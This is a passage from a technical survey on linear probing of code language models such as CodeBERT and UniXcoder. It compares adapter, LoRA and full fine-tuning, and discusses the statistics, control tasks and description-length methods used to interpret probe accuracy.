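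A linear probe with 768 inputs can overfit a few thousand examples, so it needs a penalty on large weights. The usual penalty, L2 regularization, adds the sum of the squared weights, times a coefficient, to the loss. *RAPTOR* (2026) tunes the coefficient on validation data to make the learned direction more stable. Tsatsos and Odonnat and colleagues rescaled every coordinate to mean zero and standard deviation one, then used a standard library's default coefficient.

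Rescaling matters more than usual in adapter studies. If an adapter doubles the scale of some coordinates, a probe can use them with half the weight and a quarter of the penalty, so its accuracy may rise even though the information is encoded no more linearly than before. Rescaling each model's states with the mean and standard deviation of its own training states removes this effect. Each model and layer then needs its own penalty coefficient, tuned over the same list of candidate values.

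### A split that keeps near-copies apart

Collections of code contain many functions that differ only in a variable name or a constant. A random split puts some of these near-copies in both the training and test sets, so the probe can classify a test function correctly just because it resembles a training example. An adapter that makes the representations of near-copies more similar would then raise the probe's accuracy even if it didn't improve how the model represents the property being probed.

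The remedy is to assign whole groups of related examples to one side of the split. For code, a group can be a project, and any two projects that share near-duplicate functions count as one group. A method and its misspelled version also belong in the same group. Duan removed exact duplicates and kept prompts that shared a template on the same side. Tsatsos tested each probe on a kind of prompt that was absent from its training data. Karmakar and Robbes similarly held out individual words in a keyword task in *INSPECT*. Types such as `int` and `double` could appear in training while `float` and `short` appeared only in the test, so the probe had to rely on what members of the category have in common.

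The probe's test set should also exclude functions the adapter was trained on, because the adapted model's states for those functions may not be typical. A common split of the probe's data, which *INSPECT* uses, is 60 percent for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing, with all tuning done on the validation set.

### Seeds, layer curves and sampling error

Probes train quickly. The procedure for each model and layer is to fit the probe, tune the penalty, score it once on the test set, and repeat with several seeds. Duan fitted five probes per layer, each on a different 85 percent of the training data. If the conclusion is about adapters in general, seeds for the adapter matter more than seeds for the probe, so the curve of scores by layer should show the spread over adapters. Karmakar and Robbes found that curves from small training samples jumped from layer to layer and became smoother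 with 10,000 examples.

Fine-tuning can change the shape of the curve of probe accuracy across layers. Odonnat and colleagues probed an image classifier for its task labels before and after full fine-tuning. When the images differed a lot from the pre-training data, accuracy peaked in the middle layers before fine-tuning but rose steadily to the last layer afterwards.

Before interpreting a gap between two curves, one needs to know how large a gap chance can produce. Suppose a probe classifies half of 2,000 test functions correctly. The standard error of its accuracy is

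√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 points. For two probes with independent test sets, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 1.6 points. A gap then has to exceed about 3.1 points to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

Testing two probes on the same functions allows a more precise comparison, because only the functions that exactly one probe gets right affect the gap in accuracy. If there are m such functions, the standard error of the difference is approximately √m / n. With m = 200, this is √200 / 2,000, or 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.4 points is enough to distinguish the probes. Researchers should therefore save each probe's answer to every test item as well as its accuracy.

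Both thresholds apply only to a layer chosen in advance. Searching 12 layers for the largest gap gives 12 chances to mistake noise for a real difference. Dividing the 5 percent significance level by 12 corrects for this and raises the thresholds to about 4.5 points for independent test sets and 2.0 points in the paired example. Comparing each model's best layer has the same problem if the test scores determine which layer is best. Tsatsos avoided it by choosing layers using only the training groups.

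All the accuracies in the 2021 study are multiples of 0.05, which is consistent with 2,000 test items. If that is the number, BERT's leads over CodeBERT on complexity (1.25 points) and node tags (0.45) could well be chance, but its lead of almost 5 points over GraphCodeBERT on length is too large to be. In *INSPECT*, which used a new selection of methods, BERT scored 81.3 percent on length, behind CodeBERT (82.8) and CodeBERTa (83.4), both of which it had beaten in 2021. A different dataset can change a result by more than the standard error, which only covers variation among test functions from the same source. The standard error is also too small if the probe tends to be right or wrong on functions from the same project together. Resampling whole projects gives a more realistic interval.

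### Reusing the frozen model's probe

The setup so far trains separate probes for each model. One could instead train a probe on the frozen model and apply it unchanged to the adapted one. This tests only whether the property can still be read along the same direction.

For a bottleneck adapter, the effect on a reused linear probe is easy to calculate. Let w be the probe's weights and h the state that enters the adapter. Directly after the adapter, the score is

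w · (h + U · ReLU(D · h)) = w · h + (Uᵀw) · ReLU(D · h)

The second term is the change this adapter causes. If w is orthogonal to every column of U, the score stays the same, however much the adapter changes the state in other directions. With a bottleneck of 48 in a 768-dimensional state, a randomly chosen w would have on average one sixteenth of its squared length in the column space of U. But training doesn't produce random directions, and later layers spread the change, so the effect on the score has to be measured.

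In October 2026, Tsatsos published such measurements for probes that separated harmful from harmless requests in four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Each base model had two successors, one fine-tuned on a reasoning model's outputs and one instruction-tuned chat model. All were decoders without adapters. The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, yet the reused probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a second set of prompts, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

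If rotation were the only change and both classes formed round clouds of equal spread, a reused probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes after a rotation by θ, or 87 percent at 30 degrees. In the models fine-tuned on reasoning outputs, the probes kept 88 to 98 percent, more than the cosines of their angles. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probe. Directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts. A large angle between two models' directions is therefore poor evidence that an old probe has stopped working.

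Duan's results with LoRA are less favourable to reuse. After LoRA training, probes from Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost at least 0.05 AUC in 43 percent of the tests. These results conflict less with Tsatsos's than they seem to, because the outcome depends on the property being probed. Across all the kinds of update Duan tried, losses this large occurred in 57 percent of tests for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8 percent for probes trained on XSTest, the prompt set Tsatsos used.

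Duan also trained new probes on a sample of the updated models, which recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC. The information had mostly survived, but in directions that the old probes didn't use. In a further test, a linear map from the new states to the old ones, fitted without labels, repaired all 111 failed probes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes faster drift in a model that was still training, where probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps. Undoing the rotation of the states recovered only about half of the loss, so the states had also been stretched or sheared.

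AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples, so if an adapter adds the same amount to every score, the AUC stays the same even though the old threshold now puts many examples in the wrong class. Layer curves usually plot accuracy, which does depend on the threshold.

An adapter study should therefore train new probes for its main curves and plot the reused probes as a second curve. If the reused probe fails at layer 8 but a new one does as well as the frozen model's probe, the adapter has changed how layer 8 represents the property without making it harder to decode. If both do worse, the property has become harder to decode from that layer with any linear probe. If the new probe does better than the frozen model's probe, that is evidence that the adapter made the property easier to decode, provided the gap exceeds the sampling error and the random adapter doesn't produce it too.

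## What probes have found in adapter-tuned code models

Two studies from 2023 probed code models with bottleneck adapters, but used different baselines. In one, models with adapters had slightly lower probe accuracy than frozen models. In the other, they scored up to 34 points higher than fully fine-tuned models. Both studies used the Java datasets of Karmakar and Robbes, so the probing tasks are the ones described in the previous section.

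### Language adapters in RoBERTa, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT

Saberi and colleagues probed RoBERTa, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT at every layer, with and without language adapters. They used the probes to predict code length, cyclomatic complexity and syntax-tree node tags. They published the results as curves without a table of accuracies, so readers can rank the models but can't measure the gaps exactly.

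Accuracy on the length task peaked in the lower layers, around layer 4, and fell in the higher ones. At layer 4, RoBERTa with an adapter was the most accurate of the six models. But plain RoBERTa, trained only on English text, was consistently more accurate than both code models, so it did not need the adapter to match them on this task.

The adapter had more room to improve RoBERTa on node tags. Adapted RoBERTa did worse than the code models in layers 3 to 5, matched them at layer 6 and outperformed GraphCodeBERT in layers 10 to 12. On complexity, it performed about as well as both code models.

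Saberi and colleagues take the similarity of the curves as a strong sign that adapted RoBERTa understands code structure. But matching the code models is weak evidence for that, because BERT did about as well as CodeBERT on complexity in the 2021 study without any training on code.

How probing accuracy varies across layers might be better evidence of an adapter's effect than how high the accuracy is. Karmakar and Robbes found that the code models' accuracy varied from layer to layer, while BERT's stayed fairly even. If an adapter made RoBERTa's flat accuracy curve resemble a code model's, it would have changed how the network processes code. Checking this requires comparing RoBERTa with and without the adapter, but Saberi and colleagues mostly compare adapted RoBERTa with the code models.

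They also left out the invalid-type task, the only one of the four on which every code model beat BERT in 2021. That task would have been the clearest test of whether an adapter can add what a model doesn't learn from pre-training on English.

In the two code models, the language adapters tended to lower accuracy slightly. With an adapter, CodeBERT did worse on length in most layers, and GraphCodeBERT improved in only a few. Saberi and colleagues' explanation is that an adapter trained on one language interferes with what the models had already learned about several programming languages. This is plausible, but almost any change to the hidden states might lower a probe's accuracy slightly. Testing a random adapter that changed the hidden states by the same amount would have helped to separate the two explanations.

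### The summarization gains came from other modules

The probes do not explain the same study's better-known results on code summarization. Saberi and colleagues trained only task adapters for summarization, not language adapters, and did not probe the resulting models. The table gives those models' BLEU scores, which measure how many short word sequences a generated summary shares with a human-written one.

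| Language | RoBERTa, fully fine-tuned | RoBERTa, task adapters | CodeBERT, fully fine-tuned | CodeBERT, task adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 11.17 | 12.79 | 12.16 | 14.12 |
| JavaScript | 11.90 | 14.20 | 14.90 | 15.67 |
| Go | 17.72 | 23.05 | 18.07 | 23.21 |
| Python | 18.14 | 17.72 | 19.06 | 18.47 |
| Java | 16.47 | 18.43 | 17.65 | 18.99 |
| PHP | 24.02 | 24.27 | 25.16 | 25.55 |

The task adapters beat full fine-tuning in every language except Python, with a lead of more than five points in Go. These scores are weak evidence of what the adapters learned, because about 47.8 million of the 48.7 million trained parameters in each adapted model were in the new decoder that generates the summaries.

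The decoder can't by itself explain why adapters won, since a fully fine-tuned encoder also needs a decoder to produce text. But it does make it hard to tell which part of the model is responsible for the skill. A decoder of that size may learn to work with the frozen encoder's output, in which case the adapters would add very little. A frozen encoder with a newly trained decoder and no adapters would test this, but that baseline is missing. If that model also reached about 23 on Go, the adapters would be almost unnecessary.

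For clone detection, Saberi and colleagues combined language adapters with task adapters in RoBERTa and tried leaving the language adapters out of the top layers. Models scored best without language adapters in the last layer (Java and Python) or the last two (C/C++), although the differences were very small. Clone detection therefore didn't need the language adapters in those layers, even though node tags were easier to decode there in adapted RoBERTa than in GraphCodeBERT.

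### Final-layer probes after training on code search

In *One Adapter for All Programming Languages?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) probed task adapters. They put two bottleneck adapters of size 128 in each layer of BERT, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, a newer code model that can work as an encoder or a decoder. They trained the adapters on code search, the task of finding the function that matches an English query, and fully fine-tuned a copy of each model on the same task. Then they trained linear probes on the last hidden layer.

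The table gives their accuracies in percent. The last column adds the results that Karmakar and Robbes reported for frozen models in 2021, without saying which layer they came from.

| Probe (chance level) | Model | Fully fine-tuned | Adapter | Frozen (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (20) | BERT | 23.85 | 65.20 | 76.05 |
| | CodeBERT | 24.15 | 57.95 | 68.15 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 35.25 | 44.95 | 71.10 |
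| | UniXcoder | 47.25 | 52.55 | – |
| Complexity (10) | BERT | 15.55 | 37.00 | 42.65 |
| | CodeBERT | 17.70 | 35.65 | 41.40 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 24.30 | 40.35 | 46.70 |
| | UniXcoder | 31.30 | 36.25 | – |
| Invalid types (50) | BERT | 54.10 | 79.70 | 86.85 |
| | CodeBERT | 53.60 | 87.50 | 93.85 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 61.85 | 82.30 | 97.20 |
| | UniXcoder | 86.70 | 92.65 | – |

Some of the fully fine-tuned models score close to chance. CodeBERT's 53.60 percent on invalid types is less than four points above it, and BERT's 23.85 percent on length is about as close. As in the 2021 study, the accuracies are consistent with a test set of 2,000 methods, which gives a standard error of about one point. The gaps between adapters and full fine-tuning are therefore too large to be sampling error, and even UniXcoder's gaps of five to six points are probably real.

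Wang and colleagues conclude that adapter-tuned models encode more information about code than fully fine-tuned ones, which is a fair description of the last layer. This doesn't show that the adapters taught the models anything about length, complexity or types. In all nine rows with a 2021 figure, the adapted model scored below the frozen one. Those lower scores don't show that the adapters removed information either, because the frozen models may have been probed at a better layer. Testing this would require probing the frozen models' last layers in the same way, which Wang and colleagues didn't do.

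The frozen column also shows how the two studies' findings can both be true of the same model. On the length probe, CodeBERT scores 68.15 percent when frozen, 57.95 percent with a task adapter and 24.15 percent after full fine-tuning. Saberi and colleagues compared frozen models with adapted ones and found a small loss from adapting. Wang and colleagues compared adapted models with fully fine-tuned ones and found a large advantage for adapters. The studies also trained their adapters for different tasks, one to predict masked tokens and the other to match functions with queries.

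Wang and colleagues repeated the probes at every layer of BERT, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Adapter tuning and full fine-tuning gave almost the same accuracy in the first six layers and diverged only after that, so the large differences in the table arise in the upper half of the network.

### Forgetting or a reshaped last layer

Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores after full fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something new. They conjecture that adapters avoid this by leaving the original weights unchanged, and that this preserves general knowledge of code, which helps a model trained on one programming language work on another.

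Training on code search may instead change what the last layer outputs without erasing much from the rest of the network. Code search systems typically average the last layer's states into one vector for each function. Training moves this vector closer to the vector of the matching query and further from those of other queries. A query such as "count the long words" doesn't specify how many tokens the function has or how many paths run through it, so training does little to keep either number readable in the last layer.

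The curves from Wang and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning mainly reshaped the output rather than erasing these properties from the network. Erasure should have made probes do badly at every layer, but the fully fine-tuned models kept up with the adapted ones into the middle layers, through layer 6.

Differences between the models are also evidence against forgetting as the cause of the low probe scores. Wang and colleagues proposed forgetting to explain why UniXcoder and CodeT5, an encoder-decoder code model, often got slightly worse when trained on six programming languages at once. On code search, this joint training lowered UniXcoder's scores in five of the six languages, but it raised the average mean reciprocal rank (times 100) of CodeBERT from 69.3 to 71.2 and of GraphCodeBERT from 71.3 to 72.4. If forgetting caused both the worse search results and the low probe scores, UniXcoder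 should have had the largest probe gaps, but it had the smallest.

*Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports code search scores that help to explain the order. Before fine-tuning, CodeBERT is useless for code search, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.001, and GraphCodeBERT reaches only 0.156. Full fine-tuning raises them to 0.694 and 0.713. CodeBERT improves more, and its probe gaps are larger than GraphCodeBERT's on all three tasks. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect this result if the probes were measuring how much the last layer had to change.

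Adapters may change the last layer less because the frozen blocks still add their usual output to the residual stream, and each adapter can change the stream along at most 128 of its 768 dimensions. Information about length or types can then remain alongside what the adapters add for search.

### How much each layer changes in full fine-tuning

Shi and colleagues studied full fine-tuning layer by layer, without adapters, and their results, mainly for UniXcoder, are a more direct test of the two explanations. To compare a layer before and after training, they ran 5,000 functions through both versions of the model and averaged each function's token states into one vector. They then computed the cosine similarity between every pair of functions in each version and correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation near 1 means that functions with similar vectors before training still have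 similar vectors afterward. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't affect the measure, because the angles between them stay the same.

Shi and colleagues did this for code search, clone detection, summarization, code generation and line completion. The correlation was at least 0.95 in the bottom five layers, at least 0.9 in the bottom seven and above 0.8 in the bottom nine. Only the top two layers changed greatly. In the last layer the correlation was 0.5 or lower, except for line completion. They attribute this exception to pre-training, in which UniXcoder's top layer learned to predict masked tokens, a task similar to completing code.

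This also explains why the curves from Wang and colleagues coincide in the lower layers. Full fine-tuning hardly changes those layers, so the adapters weren't protecting them from damage.

Shi and colleagues then tested whether the lower layers need to change, using a method they call Telly, which freezes the bottom layers and fine-tunes the rest. With the bottom nine layers and the embeddings frozen, the mean reciprocal rank on Python code search was 0.718, compared with 0.720 for full fine-tuning. With the bottom eleven frozen, it was still 0.694, although only 7.1 million of the 126 million parameters were trainable. Code generation depended more on the lower layers, and freezing eleven layers reduced its BLEU score from 33.82 to 27.71.

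Their probes read all the layers together instead of one at a time. Each probe received a weighted sum of the layers' states,

F = Σ λ_l · H_l, with λ_l = exp(a_l) / Σ exp(a_i)

where H_l holds the states at layer l and the numbers a_l are trained along with the probe. Because the weights λ_l are positive and sum to one, they also indicate how much the probe relied on each layer. Four tasks used this method. The lexical probe sorted tokens into five types, such as keyword and identifier. The syntactic probe decided whether a syntax tree, with the names and values removed, belonged to a given function. The semantic probe retrieved programs that solve the same problem, and the structural probe predicted cyclomatic complexity. The table compares UniXcoder before and after fine-tuning on Python code search with randomly initialized representations.

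| Probe | Random | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical (accuracy) | 76.14 | 99.98 | 99.95 |
| Syntactic (accuracy) | 64.70 | 95.60 | 95.10 |
| Semantic (mean average precision) | 46.10 | 73.25 | 71.55 |
| Structural (accuracy) | 34.80 | 89.80 | 62.20 |

Three of the four properties were almost fully preserved, which would not happen with a general loss of knowledge about code. The lexical result is weak evidence, though, because the task is so easy that a model could lose much of its lexical knowledge and still score close to 100 percent.

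Complexity is the exception, with a drop of 27.6 points. The probe didn't recover the loss even though it could have put nearly all its weight on a layer that fine-tuning barely changed. It put the most weight on the last layer both before and after fine-tuning, so much of what made complexity readable probably came from the layers that changed most. If only the top layers make a property readable, fine-tuning that reshapes those layers also makes the model forget the property.

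Wang and colleagues instead found that complexity was most readable in the middle layers. The studies used different languages, models and data, and even random representations scored 34.80 percent on the Python version of the task, so the accuracies aren't comparable. Length, which a probe can use to guess complexity, may also account for part of the disagreement.

A further experiment could separate the explanations by passing the fully fine-tuned model's layer-6 states through layers 7 to 12 of the original model and probing the result. If accuracy returned to the frozen model's level, the lower layers would have kept all the information the upper layers need to make the property readable, and only the upper layers' weights would be responsible for the loss. If accuracy stayed low, the lower layers would have lost some of that information too.

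### Adapters and LoRA on code changes

Liu, Keung and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Code Change Learning*, extended the comparison to LoRA and to two tasks about edits: predicting whether a commit (a recorded set of changes to a program) introduces a defect, and writing the message that describes a commit. They compared bottleneck adapters of size 128, LoRA modules of rank 8 on the query and value matrices, and full fine-tuning. For defect prediction they used CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder, CodeT5 and PLBART, another encoder-decoder. For commit messages they used only CodeT5, trained separately on five programming languages.

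They used the invalid-type task and built two probing tasks of their own. In one, the probe predicts whether a commit message belongs to a given change, and in the other, whether a masked line was added or deleted. They probed every layer of two models, CodeBERT tuned for defect prediction and the Java commit-message model, but only the last hidden layer of the others. The table gives last-layer accuracies in percent, averaged over the five models for defect prediction and the five languages for commit messages.

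| Trained on | Probe | Fully fine-tuned | LoRA | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect prediction | Invalid types | 78.6 | 92.8 | 91.7 |
| | Message matches change | 58.5 | 58.1 | 61.5 |
| | Line added or deleted | 70.5 | 72.4 | 72.7 |
| Commit messages | Invalid types | 86.8 | 88.1 | 84.3 |
| | Message matches change | 55.0 | 59.3 | 63.5 |
| | Line added or deleted | 77.8 | 77.0 | 82.2 |

The clearest difference is on invalid types after defect prediction, and CodeBERT accounts for more than half of it. Fully fine-tuned CodeBERT scored 54.0 percent, close to chance, while CodeBERT with either LoRA or adapters scored 91.0. Wang and colleagues had found similar scores for CodeBERT after code search, 53.60 and 87.50 respectively. CodeBERT's last layer therefore loses this property after full fine-tuning on defect prediction as well as on code search.

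LoRA and bottleneck adapters work differently inside the network but had nearly the same effect here, probably because both freeze the pre-trained weights and train few parameters. Their scores are also close to those of the frozen models in the 2021 study. CodeBERT scored 93.85 percent in that study. GraphCodeBERT scored 97.20 percent, compared with 97.5 percent under LoRA and 94.0 percent with adapters. Both methods seem to have mostly preserved the models' existing ability to recognize invalid types and added little to it.

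Most of the other differences are too small to interpret, because each probe had only 200 test examples, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for an accuracy near 60 percent. Probes on CodeBERT could barely detect whether a message matches its change, with accuracies of 50.0 percent after full fine-tuning, 50.5 with LoRA and 56.0 with adapters.

Liu and colleagues use the probes to explain why adapters and LoRA did better than full fine-tuning at defect prediction, with average F1 scores of 0.512 and 0.519 compared with 0.421. But these models also received 14 hand-made features of each commit, such as its size and history, which go straight to the classifier. Without those features, the F1 scores were 0.394 for adapters, 0.383 for LoRA and 0.380 for full fine-tuning. If better hidden states explained the advantage, it should not have depended so heavily on features from outside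 the language model.

The methods rank differently on the probes than on commit message generation. Full fine-tuning produced the best messages, with an average BLEU score of 22.16, compared with 21.60 for adapters and 19.85 for LoRA. But it came last on the probe that matches messages to changes, which seems the most relevant of the three probes. A model can evidently write good messages even when a linear probe can't recover the match from its last layer.

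These studies probed only encoders and encoder-decoders, all with fewer than 300 million parameters, so their results may not hold for the decoder-only models used in most recent adapter work. In those models, the last layer is used to predict the next token, both in pre-training and in fine-tuning on code generation. Shi and colleagues found that the last layer changed least when the new task resembled pre-training. Full fine-tuning on code generation might therefore change a decoder's last layer less than training on search changed CodeBERT's. If so, adapters and LoRA would have a smaller advantage in probes.

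### Probe scores and task scores

If probe accuracy measured the knowledge a task needs, models with better probe scores should also do better at the task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Order of Fine-tuning Matter and Why?*, tested this on CodeBERT, fully fine-tuned without adapters. They trained it on every possible sequence of one to four different tasks, chosen from clone detection, defect detection, code repair and translation between Java and C#. This gave 16 models ending in each task. They probed all 12 layers of each model for node tags and invalid types and averaged the accuracies. They then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between this average and the score on the final task.

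| Final task | Node tags | Invalid types |
|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 0.223 | 0.151 |
| Defect detection | 0.660 | 0.556 |
| Code repair | 0.158 | 0.638 |
| Code translation | 0.069 | 0.342 |

With 16 models, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.50 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and three of the eight do. Correcting for eight tests raises the threshold to about 0.65, and only the correlation between node tags and defect detection, at 0.660, narrowly exceeds it.

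At least one of the published coefficients also appears to have the wrong sign. Chen and colleagues list individual scores for the models trained last on translation, and recalculating the correlation for invalid types from these scores gives −0.34 instead of 0.342. Models that were better at translation tended to have lower probe accuracy for invalid types. For example, CodeBERT trained only on translation had an average probe accuracy of 88.5 percent and a BLEU score of 70.9. When it was first trained on repair, defect detection and clone detection, its probe accuracy was 83.1 percent and its BLEU score 74.1. The same calculation for node tags gives a weak positive correlation of 0.08, close to the published figure. The signs of the other six coefficients still need to be checked against the individual scores.

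Chen and colleagues use the invalid-type probe to explain why training on translation first makes CodeBERT worse at repair. Probe accuracy fell from 90.0 to 87.8 percent, and the repair score fell from 79.6 to 76.8. Training on repair first raised the translation score from 70.9 to 74.2, but probe accuracy rose by only a quarter of a point. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the probes don't explain this second result.

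## How to check that a probe's accuracy reflects the model

After Wang and colleagues trained an adapter for CodeBERT on code search, a linear probe on the last layer detected invalid types with 87.5 percent accuracy. That number depends on the probe and the test functions as well as on CodeBERT. The probe may have memorized labels, or needed a large training set to find a pattern that is only faintly present in the hidden states. It may also have detected something correlated with the property instead of the property itself, such as length instead of complexity. Researchers have developed checks for these problems, but most of the checks have critics.

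### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe for syntax may do little more than memorize that `return` is a keyword. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorize by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognizing each word from its hidden state and memorizing its label, so it has to guess the labels of words that don't occur in the training data. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

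Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags. The table gives their results in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is no better than the linear one at the real task, but it learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of the memorization while barely lowering accuracy. With the right settings, smaller training sets and a penalty on large weights also helped, but dropout did not reliably help.

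Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2 percent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, versus 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read in the first layer, which would help the probe predict both real and random tags. An adapter can also change how easily a probe reads word identity.

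For code, the method works directly with node tags. Each token string, such as `return` or `words`, gets one of the 20 tags at random. The method works less well for properties of whole functions, because the test functions don't occur in the training set. The probe can't have memorized their labels, so its control accuracy is at chance. Belinkov notes the same difficulty with sentences.

Shuffling labels within groups gives a more useful control. *How Much is Left?* (2026) describes a probe that predicts how many tokens a language model has still to write. One control shuffled the labels only among tokens of the same answer. The control probe could then learn each answer's average label but nothing about position, so the real probe's advantage had to come from tracking position. For cyclomatic complexity, one can shuffle the labels among functions of similar length, so that the control probe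 can learn only that long functions tend to be complex.

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn a control task, because random labels have nothing to do with the model. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running a control task on the decoder GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A probe with hidden layers scored 69.6 percent on the trained model and 45.7 percent on the random copy, and a linear probe scored 48.8 and 35.8 percent. To memorize labels, a probe has to tell words apart, and the trained model's states made that easier. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so an adapter study should report accuracy on the real task and on the control task for every model, as well as the difference between them.

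### A gain of 10 points in accuracy and 2 in selectivity

The following numbers are invented. A linear probe predicts node tags from layer 8 of a code model, with and without an adapter.

| | Frozen | With adapter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on node tags | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Accuracy on the control task | 60 | 68 | +8 |
| Selectivity | 20 | 22 | +2 |

The adapter greatly increased the probe's accuracy on syntax but barely changed its selectivity. One explanation is that the adapter moved the states of different token strings further apart. This would help the probe memorize random tags and recall that `return` is always a keyword. It would help less with a token such as `count`, which may be a variable in one function and a method name in another.

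The table doesn't show that memorization accounts for 8 of the 10 points. A better encoding of word identity may help the real and control tasks by different amounts, and accuracy on the real task has less room to grow as it nears 100 percent. A change in selectivity also has a larger sampling error than a change in accuracy, because it combines four accuracies instead of two. With 2,000 independent test tokens for each accuracy, the standard error of the change in selectivity is about 1.9 points, so the gain of 2 could be chance. A more direct check is to score the probe only on strings that take different tags in different contexts.

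### Description length

Two probes can be equally accurate even if one had to learn a far more complicated rule. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. A regular relation between states and labels shortens the message, but the description length also includes the bits needed to transmit the probe that captures this relation.

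Their online code includes this cost without transmitting any weights. The two sides agree on the probe's architecture, random seed and training procedure. The sender transmits a small first block of t₁ labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both sides train the same probe on this block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

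L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels.

In an invented example with 1,000 labels and 20 node tags, the first 100 labels take 100 × log₂ 20 = 432 bits. Suppose a probe on the frozen model needs 2 bits per label for the next 400 and 0.5 bits per label for the last 500. The total is 432 + 800 + 250 = 1,482 bits. With an adapter, the probe learns faster and needs 1 bit per label for the middle block, so the total is 1,082 bits. Both probes do equally well on the last block, so comparing their final accuracies could miss the difference.

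Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights and uses fewer bits for less precise weights. The two codes gave similar results. In ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 96.3 percent on the control task but only 93.7 on real part-of-speech tags. A word has the same vector in every sentence at this layer, which makes the control task easier because each word always has the same random tag. The variational code still needed 267 kilobits for the random tags and only 163 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of ten probe configurations, but the description length was never shorter for it.

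Description length also separates trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another tagging experiment, replacing the weights above ELMo's embeddings with random ones reduced accuracy only from 97.8 to 95.7 percent, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Description length should therefore help compare a trained adapter with a random one. With source code, near-copies of a function in different blocks would artificially reduce the number of bits needed to encode the later labels, so each project should stay within one block.

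However, a short label encoding doesn't establish which property the probe reads. If input length predicts complexity well, complexity labels will compress well even if the model's states represent only length.

### What a perfect probe would find

Pimentel and colleagues, who argued that hidden states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, reject the idea of restricting probes. For any probe, they use the bound

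I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − loss

where R is the hidden state, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and the loss is the probe's average cross-entropy, all in bits. A better probe has a lower loss and so gives a closer estimate of the mutual information. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex, and it makes no sense to ask whether the model encodes the task or the probe has learned it. Pimentel and colleagues also object that control tasks penalize memorization, although knowing a language partly consists of having memorized its words.

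Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show why the estimates are hard to interpret as mutual information. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a table of fixed word vectors, on part-of-speech tags in eleven languages. If BERT's states identify the word, as they assume, those states contain at least as much information about its tag as its fastText vector does. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. They attribute this to the probes having too little training data to learn to extract all the information. The estimates therefore partly measured how easily a probe could extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

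Hewitt and colleagues reply that probing should estimate usable information rather than mutual information. Usable information depends on the chosen family of probes. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes another measure, which depends on how much data the probe learns from. Under either definition, processing can make a property more available, so its availability can differ between frozen and adapted models.

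Restricting the family to linear probes doesn't guarantee that accuracy reflects the model. Klindt (2026) points out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one, allows a linear readout. The argument concerns vision models, but it is also a reason to include a random adapter in the comparison.

These arguments mostly affect how one should word claims about adapters. It is hard to defend the claim that an adapter added information about syntax if the frozen states already determine the program. An experiment can, however, test whether the adapter made syntax easier to predict for a linear probe trained on 6,000 functions.

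### Length and complexity

Longer functions tend to have higher cyclomatic complexity, because they have more room for branches. These two Python functions are exceptions:

```python
def describe(order):
    name = order.customer.name
    city = order.customer.city
    total = order.total
    return name + " in " + city + " owes " + str(total)

def sign(x):
    if x > 0: return 1
    if x < 0: return -1
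    return 0
```

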